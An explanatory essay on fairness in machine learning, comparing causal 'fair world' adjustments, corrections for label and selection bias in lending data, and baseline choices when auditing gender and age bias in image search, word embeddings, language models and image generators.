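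The researchers then gave the method a deliberately wrong graph, which omitted the arrow from sex to age even though sex affected age in the simulated data. The method reduced the gap from 17.2 points to 3.6.

These results show that the method can recover a fair world if that world follows the method's own rules. The simulation created its fair world by giving women the corresponding values from men's distributions. The method assumes this same idea of fairness, so simulations of this kind cannot show that the idea is right.

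They also applied the method to 1,000 real loan records from Germany. For one 22-year-old woman with small savings, the predicted chance of being a good credit risk rose from 58 to 79 percent, most likely because the adjustment moved her out of the small-savings category. The researchers chose their graph as an illustration, so the increase does not prove that anyone discriminated against her.

In a similar illustration, Bothmann and colleagues adjusted the COMPAS data to represent a fair world. The adjustment reduced one 63-year-old nonwhite man's prior offenses from 23 to 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 83 to 30 percent. Predictions for white people also changed, because the retrained model gave prior offenses less weight. The prediction for a 50-year-old white woman with 30 prior offenses fell from 94 to 53 percent, though her record was unchanged. Prior offenses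 might be less predictive in a fair world, or the model might be too simple, but there are no fair-world data to test either explanation.

### What the mathematics leaves open

Someone still has to decide which paths are unjust. Suppose 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women would repay a loan. Women's lower pay accounts for 12 points of the gap, and differences in field of study account for the other 8. If only the pay gap is unjust, 42 percent of women would repay in the fair world. If the difference in fields is also unjust, perhaps because teachers discouraged girls from studying engineering, the figure is 50 percent. Nabi and Shpitser leave this decision to people who know the domain, as does *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024).

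The method also needs a reference group. Giving women men's incomes removes the gap, but so does giving men women's incomes, or moving both groups to a point in between. For a 30-year-old woman and a 30-year-old man who are each at the 70th percentile, the results would be:

| Reference | Fair-world income of both | Predicted repayment of both |
|---|---|---|
| Men's incomes | $52,000 | 72% |
| Halfway between | $46,000 | 66% |
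| Women's incomes | $40,000 | 60% |

Bothmann and colleagues consider these choices equally valid ways of removing the effect of sex. In their simulations, switching the reference group changed the overall level of the predictions but hardly changed the order of individuals. For a bank with a fixed number of loans, only the order matters. But a bank that approves everyone above 70 percent would lend to both of these people under the first choice and to neither under the others. The researchers recommend adjusting the smaller group toward the larger one because this gives better statistical estimates, but that doesn't establish which world would be just.

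The data also don't show that people would keep their ranks. In the simple equations, a man earns $45,000 + U and a woman earns $35,000 + U. If U is equally likely to be a given amount above or below zero, changing the women's equation to $35,000 − U would leave the distribution of women's incomes the same. But a woman who earns $40,000 would earn $50,000 as a man under the original equation. Under the new one, her U would be −$5,000, so she would also earn $40,000 as a man.

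A partial reversal of ranks is plausible, though a complete one is far-fetched. If employers reward assertive men and punish assertive women, some of the lowest-paid women might be among the best paid in a fair world. Keeping the women's current ranks would then preserve part of the injustice. Bothmann and colleagues call their method "quasi-individual" because, as they acknowledge, nobody can observe how much discrimination has harmed a particular individual. Rosenblatt defends keeping the order within each group by arguing that a clear and stable order makes an algorithm more trustworthy.

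### Can sex be separated from its effects?

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) objects to the causal graphs themselves. Drawing an arrow from sex to field of study assumes that sex is a trait, like shoe size, that a person has first and that then causes something separate. Pearl's approach also assumes modularity, meaning that we can change one causal relationship without changing the others.

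Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Going to Sunday Mass and accepting the authority of the Pope are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of it. Modularity implies that every Catholic could start attending Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd, and they think the same mistake occurs with sex, because people's view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman.

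Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because more women applied to the competitive ones. A causal analyst would separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through choice of department, and might call only the direct effect discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the link between sex and certain subjects is part of why we worry about sex discrimination, so we can't isolate "sex on its own" by setting that link aside.

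Kusner and colleagues offered one answer to doubts about treating race and sex as causes. They regard changing someone's race or sex as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Changing the name on a job application is one such change, but it doesn't capture the effects of a whole upbringing.

The rank-preserving method avoids part of the problem because it changes a woman's income and field of study but not her sex, so nobody has to imagine what she would be like as a man. But it still needs modularity, since it assumes we can remove the effect of sex on income without changing how income affects repayment. Being a woman would also mean something different in a world where sex had no effect on study or pay. A defender of the FiND world can accept this and say that this change is the purpose of the ideal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann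 themselves want researchers to ask how a group's social meaning would change if the features that make it up were different.

The objection is more serious for the numbers. If as many women as men became engineers, engineers' pay might change, and so might men's pay in general. Men's present incomes would then be a poor guide to what anyone would earn in the fair world.

### Can anyone check the graph?

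Different causal models can fit the same records, as the visa example showed. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experimental data on every variable generally can't settle which counterfactual assumptions are right. For example, even if an experimenter could assign people's sex at random, the two equations for women's income would still predict the same incomes.

Mistakes in the arrows also matter. The loan graph has no arrow from field of study to income, although engineers usually earn more than historians. Part of the pay gap may therefore come from the choice of field, in which case a bank that used this graph to remove only the unfair part would remove too much. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that anyone who uses counterfactual fairness must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how to judge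 which are closest to ours.

Kusner and colleagues reply that a causal model is a conjecture that new data may overturn, and that stating it openly is better than relying on hidden assumptions. If experts disagree about the causal graph, a developer can look for predictions that are approximately fair under each of the competing models. Using observed data as the baseline also requires an assumption, "what you see is what you get", but a causal model requires many more. A bank could choose the ones that suit it.

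### Worse by every stated aim

A more practical objection is that some causal definitions lead to decisions nobody would want. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college that wants its students to graduate and also values diversity. Race affects applicants' earlier educational opportunities, which affect their preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test scores.

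Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and found the best admissions policy that satisfied each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy would have produced more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. Anyone who valued graduation and was positive or neutral about diversity would have preferred that alternative, which makes the policy that satisfied the definition what economists call Pareto dominated. The researchers prove that, for most of these definitions, the best policy is Pareto dominated in almost every situation that meets some fairly mild conditions.

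Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, since it required the college to admit everyone with the same probability. To see why, suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 60 percent chance. If their race had been different, they might have had any test score, so their chance would be an average over all the scores in the other group. Counterfactual fairness requires that average to be 60 percent too. Since nobody has a better chance than 60 percent, everyone in the other group must have exactly 60 percent. The same comparison in the other direction gives everyone in the first group 60 percent.

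To see how bad a lottery can be, suppose 50 people from each group apply for 10 places. Well-prepared applicants have a 90 percent chance of graduating, and the others 40 percent. Test scores show who is well prepared: 20 applicants in the advantaged group and 10 in the disadvantaged group.

| Policy | Admitted from the disadvantaged group | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 5 on average | 5.5 |
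| 4 well-prepared applicants from the advantaged group and 6 from the other | 6 | 9 |

The lottery result depends on uncertainty about what each applicant's score would have been. If race lowered every score in one group by exactly 50 points, each applicant would have only one alternative score, and the college could satisfy the definition by setting that group's threshold 50 points lower. The rank-preserving method similarly assumes that each woman has exactly one fair-world income, so the lottery result does not apply to it. But Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such fixed relationships to be rare in practice.

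Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the wider result isn't a weakness specific to ideal baselines. The wider result also depends on the assumption that a policy should be judged by how many students graduate and how diverse they are. Someone might instead believe that applicants have a right not to lose a place because of their race, even if respecting that right means fewer graduates. But a lottery is an odd way to respect that right, because it turns away well-prepared applicants from the disadvantaged group to make room for people who are less likely to graduate.

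## Can fair labels be recovered from biased data?

The prejudiced loan officers refused 200 women who would have repaid, and the bank does not know which ones. It may still be able to train a classifier that approves them if it makes assumptions about the truth and how the officers distorted it. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach the fair world framework.

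The framework starts from a fair world that nobody can observe, with its own distribution P of features, groups and labels. A bias process turns P into P_D, the distribution that the records come from. The developer has only the records but wants a model that would be accurate in the fair world. Building that model requires two assumptions, one about what the fair world is like (for example, that men and women repay equally often) and one about how the bias arose.

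Favier and colleagues study label bias, which changes some people's labels, and selection bias, which leaves some people out of the records. They assume that each bias depends only on a person's group and true label.

### Why the trade-off can disappear

Researchers often report that making a classifier fairer makes it less accurate. But they usually measure accuracy against recorded labels. At the prejudiced bank, 200 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, which reverses the result:

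| Classifier | Gap in approval rates | Accuracy against the officers' decisions | Accuracy against ability to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the officers | 20 points | 100% | 90% |
| Approves everyone who would repay | 0 points | 90% | 100% |

An auditor with only the officers' decisions would conclude that equal approval rates reduce accuracy by 10 points, but that apparent loss comes from the officers' mistakes.

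Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, showed the same reversal in experiments. They simulated data based on the COMPAS records, making the true labels independent of the protected attribute, and then introduced label bias. They trained several classifiers that differed only in how strongly the training pushed them toward equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the true ones.

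This result is partly built in, because the true labels already satisfied demographic parity. Wick and colleagues reply that it was still not guaranteed, since a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies demographic parity. They accept that if the groups really differ, enforcing equality could reduce accuracy and their conclusions would not apply.

Real data with two sets of labels are rare, but *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used a dataset of 856 school pupils that records both how people guessed each pupil would do at school and how the pupil actually did. The researchers trained models on the guesses. Fairness and accuracy conflicted when the researchers tested the models against the guesses, but tended to improve together when the models were tested against the actual results. The actual results are probably somewhat biased too, though much less than the guesses.

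### When a fairness constraint finds the best classifier

If the labels are wrong, a fairness constraint might lead a learning algorithm to a better classifier. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this can happen with equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups.

Suppose 3,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans. The best classifier that anyone could build from their features approves half of each group. Of the people it approves, 80 percent would repay, and so would 20 percent of the people it refuses. The officers then mislabel half of the women who would repay, chosen at random, as defaulters. The labels look like this:

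| | Best classifier approves | Best classifier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Men labeled as repayers | 1,200 | 300 |
| Men labeled as defaulters | 300 | 1,200 |
| Women labeled as repayers | 200 | 50 |
| Women labeled as defaulters | 300 | 450 |

Even among the women the best classifier approves, most are now labelled "defaulter", so an algorithm trained only to match the labels will refuse every woman.

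Equal opportunity rules this out, because refusing every woman gives women a true positive rate of zero. The algorithm would have to refuse every man as well, and it would then disagree with the labels of 1,500 men. The best classifier satisfies the constraint. Measured against the biased labels, its true positive rate is 80 percent for both men (1,200 out of 1,500) and women (200 out of 250).

| Classifier | Disagreements with the labels | Actual mistakes |
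|---|---|---|
| Best for men, refuses every woman | 850 | 1,100 |
| Refuses everyone | 1,750 | 2,000 |
| Best classifier | 950 | 800 |

The constraint makes the algorithm choose the best classifier instead of the one with 850 disagreements. The best classifier agrees less with the labels but makes 300 fewer actual mistakes.

Write r for women's share of the applicants, η for the best classifier's error rate and ν for the share of repaying women whom the officers mislabel. If nobody is missing from the records, the method works when

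(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

In the example, r = 0.25, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, so the left side is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The method works best when the disadvantaged group is small, because an algorithm that refuses all of its members must then make many mistakes about the larger group. If women are at most a quarter of applicants and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, the condition holds for any ν below 1.

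Equalized odds would not work here because it also requires equal false positive rates. Measured against the biased labels, the best classifier has a false positive rate of 20 percent for men (300 of 1,500) and 40 percent for women (300 of 750), so it would violate the constraint.

Blum and Stangl say that a demographic parity constraint fails too, which is true if people are missing from the records. Suppose the best classifier makes no mistakes and would approve half of each group. If half of the women who would repay are missing, it would approve only a third of the women on record, which violates the constraint. But the claim seems wrong for mislabeling alone, because changing labels doesn't change whom a classifier approves. The best classifier in the example would still approve half of the men and half of the women, however the officers label them.

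The proof depends on strong assumptions. The groups must have equal base rates, the best classifier must be wrong equally often in each, and data must be unlimited. The officers' mistakes must also be unrelated to the women's other features. If the officers had mislabeled the same number of women, 250, but only women whom the best classifier approves, its true positive rate for women would fall to 60 percent (150 of 250), and equal opportunity would rule it out as well.

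*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other fairness constraints, kinds of bias and data distributions. The extended result still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair on the true data, and also to be robust in a technical sense.

### Giving some records more weight

Another approach keeps the labels but gives some records more weight than others. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that whoever produced the labels was trying to be accurate but had a prejudice. Formally, they assume that the biased labels are as close as possible to the true ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, for a given amount of bias.

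If the true labels satisfy demographic parity, this assumption leads to a simple correction. For every woman,

true odds of a positive label = recorded odds × k,

where the odds are the probability of a positive label divided by the probability of a negative one, and k is the same for all women. The bank doesn't know k, so an algorithm searches for it:

1. Train a classifier with equal weight on every record.
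2. Compare its approval rate for women with its overall approval rate.
3. If the rate for women is too low, give more weight to women with positive labels and less to women with negative ones.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the rates match.

Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of applicants.

They tested the method on a standard set of handwritten digit images. They changed the labels of a random 20 percent of the training images to "2" and set a target that only 10 percent of the algorithm's answers should be 2. A classifier trained on the bad labels without correction got 88.18 percent of test images right. Reweighting raised this to 96.16 percent, close to the 97.85 percent from training on the true labels.

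In this test, the researchers knew the true labels and the correct share of 2s. They knew neither when they applied the method to American census data on income. Reweighting reduced their measure of departure from demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, but the error rate rose from 14.15 to 16.51 percent. This might be a real loss of accuracy, or the recorded incomes might be the wrong standard for judging accuracy, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

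### When people are missing from the records

Selection bias needs a different correction. Favier and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its system treated people of other nationalities as a higher risk. The training data relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have been more likely to report a foreigner than a Dutch citizen for the same offense. If so, many Dutch people who committed fraud were missing from the data.

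In a case like this, even a perfectly fair model can look unfair when tested on the records. Suppose 500 women engineers each have a 90 percent chance of repaying a loan and 500 women historians each have a 10 percent chance. Overall, half of the women would repay, the same share as among men. If half of the women who would repay are missing from the records, 275 engineers and 475 historians remain. A model that gives every woman her correct score will give the women on record an average of

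(275 × 90% + 475 × 10%) / 750 = 39%,

compared with 50 percent for men. A developer who forces the averages to match on these records will push women's scores too high.

Favier and colleagues use this to explain another of Wick and colleagues' results. Most of the fairness methods in those experiments handled label bias but overcorrected under selection bias. The exception measured the gap between groups on a separate, unlabeled but representative sample of people, so the missing records did not distort the measurement.

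The theory is less good at predicting which method will correct selection bias. An older form of reweighting should work in principle, but it performed poorly in Favier and colleagues' own simulations, and they could only guess why.

### Which constraints survive which errors?

A bank may care less about finding the best classifier than about whether a fairness constraint will still hold for real applicants after training on faulty data. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) analyzed this question in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* for a lender that approves everyone who scores above a threshold that can differ between groups.

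| Error in the training data | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified members of the disadvantaged group have negative labels | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Some unqualified members of the advantaged group have positive labels | Holds | Usually fails | Holds |
| The features of the disadvantaged group look worse than they are | Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails |

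A constraint fails when errors corrupt the data it relies on. If officers label some qualified women as unqualified at random, the women who keep their positive labels are still typical of qualified women, so the true positive rate remains reliable. But the women with negative labels now include some who are qualified, which distorts the false positive rate. Errors in features are a bigger problem because they usually affect both rates.

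A constraint can hold even though the decisions get worse. When officers mislabel qualified women, the lender sets its thresholds too high for both women and men. Both groups may have the same true positive rate, but it is lower than it should be.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. They treated the recorded repayment rates as correct and then lowered the rates for Black borrowers in the training data. Without a fairness constraint, even relatively small errors led the lender to refuse every Black applicant. All the constraints prevented this. As expected, demographic parity and equal true positive rates still held for the real borrowers, while the gap in false positive rates grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 4.

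### Could the records have come from the assumed fair world?

All of these corrections assume a particular fair world, and sometimes the records can show that the assumption is wrong. Favier and colleagues prove this for the case where the fair world has demographic parity, meaning that the same share q of each group has a positive label, and bias mislabels people at random within each group.

For one group, let s be the share of people whose recorded label is positive. Sort the group into categories by their features, such as their highest degree. Let M₁ be the highest share of positive labels in any category, and M₀ the highest share of negative labels in any category. Then

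1 − (1 − s)/M₀ ≤ q ≤ s/M₁.

If two-thirds of the women with PhDs have positive labels, the officers can't have mislabeled more than a third of the women who deserved a positive label, because random mistakes would have affected women with PhDs as much as other women. The upper limit on the true share of positive labels among women is therefore one and a half times the recorded share. The same reasoning about negative labels gives the lower limit.

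Men and women must have the same q in the fair world, so their two ranges have to overlap. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with two small invented datasets, which show how many people had positive labels:

| Highest degree | Dataset 1, men | Dataset 1, women | Dataset 2, men | Dataset 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
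| PhD | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Everyone | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |

In dataset 1, every man with a PhD has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. For men, s = 5/7 and both M₁ and M₀ are 1, so q must be exactly 5/7, or about 71 percent. For women, s = 10/37, M₁ = 2/3 and M₀ = 1. The lower limit is 1 − 27/37 = 10/37 and the upper limit is (10/37)/(2/3) = 15/37, so q must be between 27 and 41 percent. These ranges don't overlap, so if the shares are typical of the wider population, random mislabeling could not have produced dataset 1 from a world with demographic parity.

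In dataset 2, M₁ and M₀ are both 2/3 for men and for women. The formula gives a range from 1/3 to 5/6 for men and from 1/6 to 2/3 for women. Any q from 1/3 to 2/3 fits both. Dataset 2 could therefore have come from a world with demographic parity. This doesn't show that it did, because the records would look the same if nobody had mislabeled anyone.

The answer also depends on which fair world we assume. Favier and colleagues consider another in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely to have a positive label, though one sex may have more degrees. They call this "We're All Equal", a phrase that Friedler and colleagues use for equality between whole groups. This assumption reverses the verdicts on the two datasets. In dataset 1, the rate of positive labels for women is exactly two-thirds of the rate for men at every degree level, as it would be if someone had mislabeled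 at random a third of the women who deserved a positive label. In dataset 2, men and women have equal rates at the bachelor's and PhD levels but not at the master's level, and random mislabeling can't produce that pattern.

Selection bias is even harder to rule out. Favier and colleagues prove that selection bias can produce any dataset from a world with demographic parity. For example, it could explain dataset 1 if every man was recorded but women who deserved a positive label were only 15 percent as likely to be recorded as other women.

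The test for mislabeling has practical limits too. It requires knowing the true rate of positive labels in every category, which is hard with small samples. Real data are also likely to include some people whose labels are nearly certain, as in dataset 1. The researchers acknowledge that the strict form of their condition is unrealistic.

### A test of causal preprocessing

Causal methods try to correct the features as well as the labels. Leininger and colleagues tested two of them, fairadapt and the rank-preserving method, on 25 simulated sets of loan applications for which they also generated the true fair world. They trained a model on each version of the data and measured the average gaps between groups, in percentage points:

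| Data | Approval rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 17.5 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| True fair world | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| fairadapt | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Rank-preserving method | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Both methods came close to the true fair world. The researchers also trained models on the unadjusted data with increasingly strong pressure toward equal average predictions. The fairer models performed worse on real-world test data but better on data from the fair world and on data adjusted by either method.

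They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9 percent of white applicants and 48.6 percent of Black applicants. Either adjustment reduced all four gaps from between 10.9 and 19.1 points to 2.5 points or less. The models ranked applicants about as well as before, and the fairer models again performed better on the adjusted data.

The mortgage result is weaker evidence than the simulation because nobody knows which labels these applicants would have in a fair world. The researchers tested the adjustment on data that the same adjustment had produced. A model that treats the groups equally will tend to do better on data adjusted to make them equal, even if the adjustment changed the wrong people's labels. The labels also record whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it.

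Leininger and colleagues also warn that both methods may work less well if the causal graph is wrong.

### Different histories, same records

Even if a bank assumes equal base rates, more than one explanation can fit its records. Suppose the prejudiced bank's 1,000 women applicants are 500 engineers and 500 historians, and its officers approved 270 of the engineers and 30 of the historians. The table shows the share of each group that would repay under three explanations of these decisions.

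| Account of the records | Engineers | Historians | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officers were right about everyone | 54% | 6% | 30% |
| The officers refused 40 percent of the women who would repay, at random | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| The officers' bias took the form that Jiang and Nachum assume | 81% | 19% | 50% |

The lower two rows give women the same base rate as men, 50 percent, but differ for individuals. A bank that lends to anyone with at least an 85 percent chance of repaying would approve the engineers under random refusals but not under Jiang and Nachum's assumption.

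Engineers rank above historians in every row. Favier and colleagues point out that corrections of this kind never change the order of people within a group, so they amount to choosing a different threshold for each group. But many bias processes usually fit the same records, so a developer can't tell which thresholds are right without outside information.

An audit could supply some of that information. Blum and Stangl cite a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with invented résumés and varied whether the name sounded white or Black. The bank could similarly give its officers matched applications from men and women in each field. If the officers' only mistakes were wrongful refusals, and these were random, they turned down 40 percent of the creditworthy women in both fields. Under Jiang and Nachum's assumption instead, they turned down about a third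 of the creditworthy engineers and two-thirds of the creditworthy historians.

Random assignment would be more direct. The bank could lend to 100 randomly chosen women historians and see how many repaid. Under the three accounts, about 6, 10 and 19 would repay. The trial would cost the bank money and leave most of these women with a debt they couldn't repay, so a smaller trial among applicants near the threshold might be more acceptable.

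In other fields, a better measurement may already exist, such as the pupils' actual results or the blood tests that revealed undiagnosed diabetes. With a small sample of better labels, the developer can check how often the ordinary labels are wrong in each group and use those error rates to correct a much larger dataset.

This evidence would not be enough for the women whose employers had underpaid them, because it shows only whether a woman can repay on her present salary.

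## How does the verdict on one system change with the baseline?

A bank can lend to someone and see whether she repays, but no later event shows whether a picture of an engineer should have shown a woman. Anyone who audits an image generator therefore has to choose a baseline to compare its pictures with. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 percent of engineers are women and that a generator shows women in 30 of 100 pictures of engineers. It over-represents women by 10 percentage points relative to the workforce, but under-represents them by 20 points relative to equal shares of men and women. An auditor who uses the workforce as the baseline would ask the developer to show fewer women, and an auditor who uses equal shares would ask for more.

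The two auditors would not always disagree:

| Women in the pictures | Against the workforce (20%) | Against equal shares (50%) | What the auditors ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points too low | 40 points too low | Both want more women |
| 30% | 10 points too high | 20 points too low | One wants fewer, the other more |
| 60% | 40 points too high | 10 points too high | Both want fewer women |

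They want opposite changes only when the generator's figure lies between the two baselines. Write x for the share of women in the pictures, r for their share of the workforce and i for the ideal share. If x is between r and i, then

(x − r) + (i − x) = i − r.

In the example, the two gaps add up to 30 points as long as x lies between the two baselines, so every point the developer takes off one gap is added to the other. If x is outside that range, a single change can reduce both gaps, and a finding of bias is much harder to dispute because it holds whichever baseline is right.

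An equal share for each group is only one possible ideal. If a causal model implied that 28 percent of engineers would be women in a world without discrimination, a generator that showed 30 percent would slightly overrepresent women relative to both that ideal and the actual workforce.

### Image searches for occupations

Researchers asked this question about search engines before image generators were common. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded Google's top 100 images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. Paid online workers recorded whether the images showed men or women. The researchers dropped occupations whose images were hard to label and compared the remaining 45 with employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

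The search results were fairly close to the real figures, with two slight distortions. In an occupation where half the workers were women, about 45 percent of the pictures showed women. That is about 5 percentage points too low whether the baseline is the actual workforce or equal shares, since the two are the same in this occupation.

The results also seemed to exaggerate stereotypes, so that an occupation with mostly male workers had an even higher share of men in its pictures. This moves the results away from both baselines, because women's share of the pictures falls below their share of the workforce, which is already below half. The evidence for exaggeration was weaker, however. A statistical model that included it fitted the data better than one without it, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

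In male-dominated occupations the two distortions added up, and in female-dominated ones they roughly canceled out. If 90% of the workers in an occupation are women and 90% of the pictures show women, an auditor who compares the pictures with the workforce will find no gap, but one who compares them with an equal split will find a gap of 40 percentage points.

A search engine could match either baseline exactly and still be biased in how its pictures portray men and women. Many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were sexualized caricatures and almost certainly not real construction workers. Across occupations, raters found pictures of the less common sex slightly less professional and less appropriate, though the raters' own stereotypes may explain part of this.

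Kay and colleagues also tested whether search results affect what people believe. They asked participants what share of workers in an occupation were women, waited two weeks, showed them search results with an altered balance of men and women, and asked again. The first guesses were quite accurate. On average, about 7 percent of the second guess came from the results people had just seen. Someone who first guessed 20 percent and then saw equal numbers of men and women would raise the guess by roughly 2 percentage points.

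That small effect can support either baseline. Showing equal numbers would make an accurate belief about the workforce slightly less accurate. But beliefs about who does a job can influence who tries to enter it, and repeated exposure might have a larger effect than one search. Users' preferences also complicate the choice, because participants rated results higher when they matched the stereotype of an occupation.

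The researchers described three options for a search engine: keep the exaggeration, match the workforce, or show equal numbers. They declined to recommend one. In *Who's a CEO?* (2015), the University of Washington's press release about the study, Munson hoped designers would at least make "conscious choices" about the consequences.

The image search for "CEO" became the standard example. Hellström and colleagues report that women ran only 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, that the search returned mostly men, and that Google reportedly changed its algorithm to show more women. They treat this change as a choice to represent the world as it should be. But an increase alone is not enough to tell which baseline was used. Raising the share of women in the results from 2 to 5 percent would bring it closer to the Fortune 500 figure, while raising it from 5 to 20 percent would move it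 further away. The Fortune 500 is also a small and unusual set of employers, and a count of the heads of all companies might give a different figure for the world as it is.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues later found, in *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), that the growth of images online has made gender bias significantly worse.

### Should "engineer" be closer to "he"?

A similar disagreement arose over word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts in the training text get similar numbers, so embeddings tend to link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.

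In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) treated such associations as bias to remove. According to Hellström and colleagues, the method changes the embeddings so that words for occupations are equally far from the two words in a pair such as "he" and "she".

In a toy version with two numbers per word, the first number represents gender and the second represents everything else. Suppose "he" is at (1, 0), "she" is at (−1, 0) and "engineer" is at (0.6, 2). "Engineer" is then about 2.04 from "he" and 2.56 from "she". Setting its first number to zero moves it to (0, 2), which is about 2.24 from both. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, so the method first finds the direction that represents gender and then removes each occupation's component along it.

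Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used a test that also starts from equality. It checks whether one set of words, such as "programmer, engineer, scientist", is closer to male words and another, such as "nurse, teacher, librarian", is closer to female words. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets do not differ. But they also found that the gender associations of occupation words were closely related to the share of women in each occupation.

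Given that result, the same number can count as accurate or as an error, depending on the baseline. In the toy example, a workforce of 80 percent men and 20 percent women has an average position of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on the gender scale, which is where "engineer" was. If the baseline is the observed workforce, 0.6 is correct and the "debiased" value of 0 is wrong, but if the baseline is equal association, 0 is correct and 0.6 is wrong.

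However, a correlation with employment figures does not show that the associations are accurate. Suppose three occupations have 20, 50 and 80 percent women, and a system represents them as having 5, 50 and 95 percent. The correlation is perfect, but the system exaggerates the imbalance in two of the three. The 15-point exaggeration is a fault under either baseline. The choice of baseline affects only the verdict on the remaining imbalance, which matches actual employment.

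Removing the associations also proved harder than it first seemed. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that debiasing methods cover up gender bias in embeddings without removing it. Hellström and colleagues warn that the remaining bias can pass into other systems that use the embeddings.

### A stereotype the census does not support

For some stereotypes, the verdict is the same whether the baseline is the real world or equality. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), published in Nature, studies how old men and women look in almost 1.4 million online pictures and videos, which came from YouTube, Flickr, Wikipedia, Google and the film database IMDb. It also studies how nine language models link age with gender. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce,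 so the expected age gap is zero under either baseline.

There was a gap on every platform. The researchers also matched 867 occupations and other categories from Google Images to census data. They compared whole industries because the census did not break down age by sex within each occupation. In both production and services, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google Images showed the men as older. The bias toward younger women was strongest for occupations with higher status and pay.

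The language models had learned the same association. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, categories that were more male also tended to be older, with a correlation of 0.87. The model's associations also helped predict the real ages of men and women in different occupations, which again shows that an association can contain accurate information and still be distorted overall.

In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations and then estimated the average age of people who do those jobs. Others searched for unrelated things, such as apples, before making their estimates. Compared with this second group, people who had chosen a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who had chosen one of a man, 0.64 years higher.

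Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. The women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When it scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age helped men more than women. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

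The observed baseline is harder to choose in another case from the study. Among celebrities on IMDb whose true ages were public, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in their pictures. Those pictures accurately record who became famous and when they were photographed. They look distorted only when we compare film stars with the whole workforce. The researchers think hiring biases in entertainment probably explain part of the gap, which would make it a societal bias in accurate data.

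### What should an image generator show?

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2022 to 2025 on bias in image generators. Some studies aimed for equal shares, such as half men and half women. Others aimed to match outside statistics, usually American employment or census figures. A third kind measured whether the generator worked equally well for different groups, for example whether it followed prompts describing women as closely as prompts describing men.

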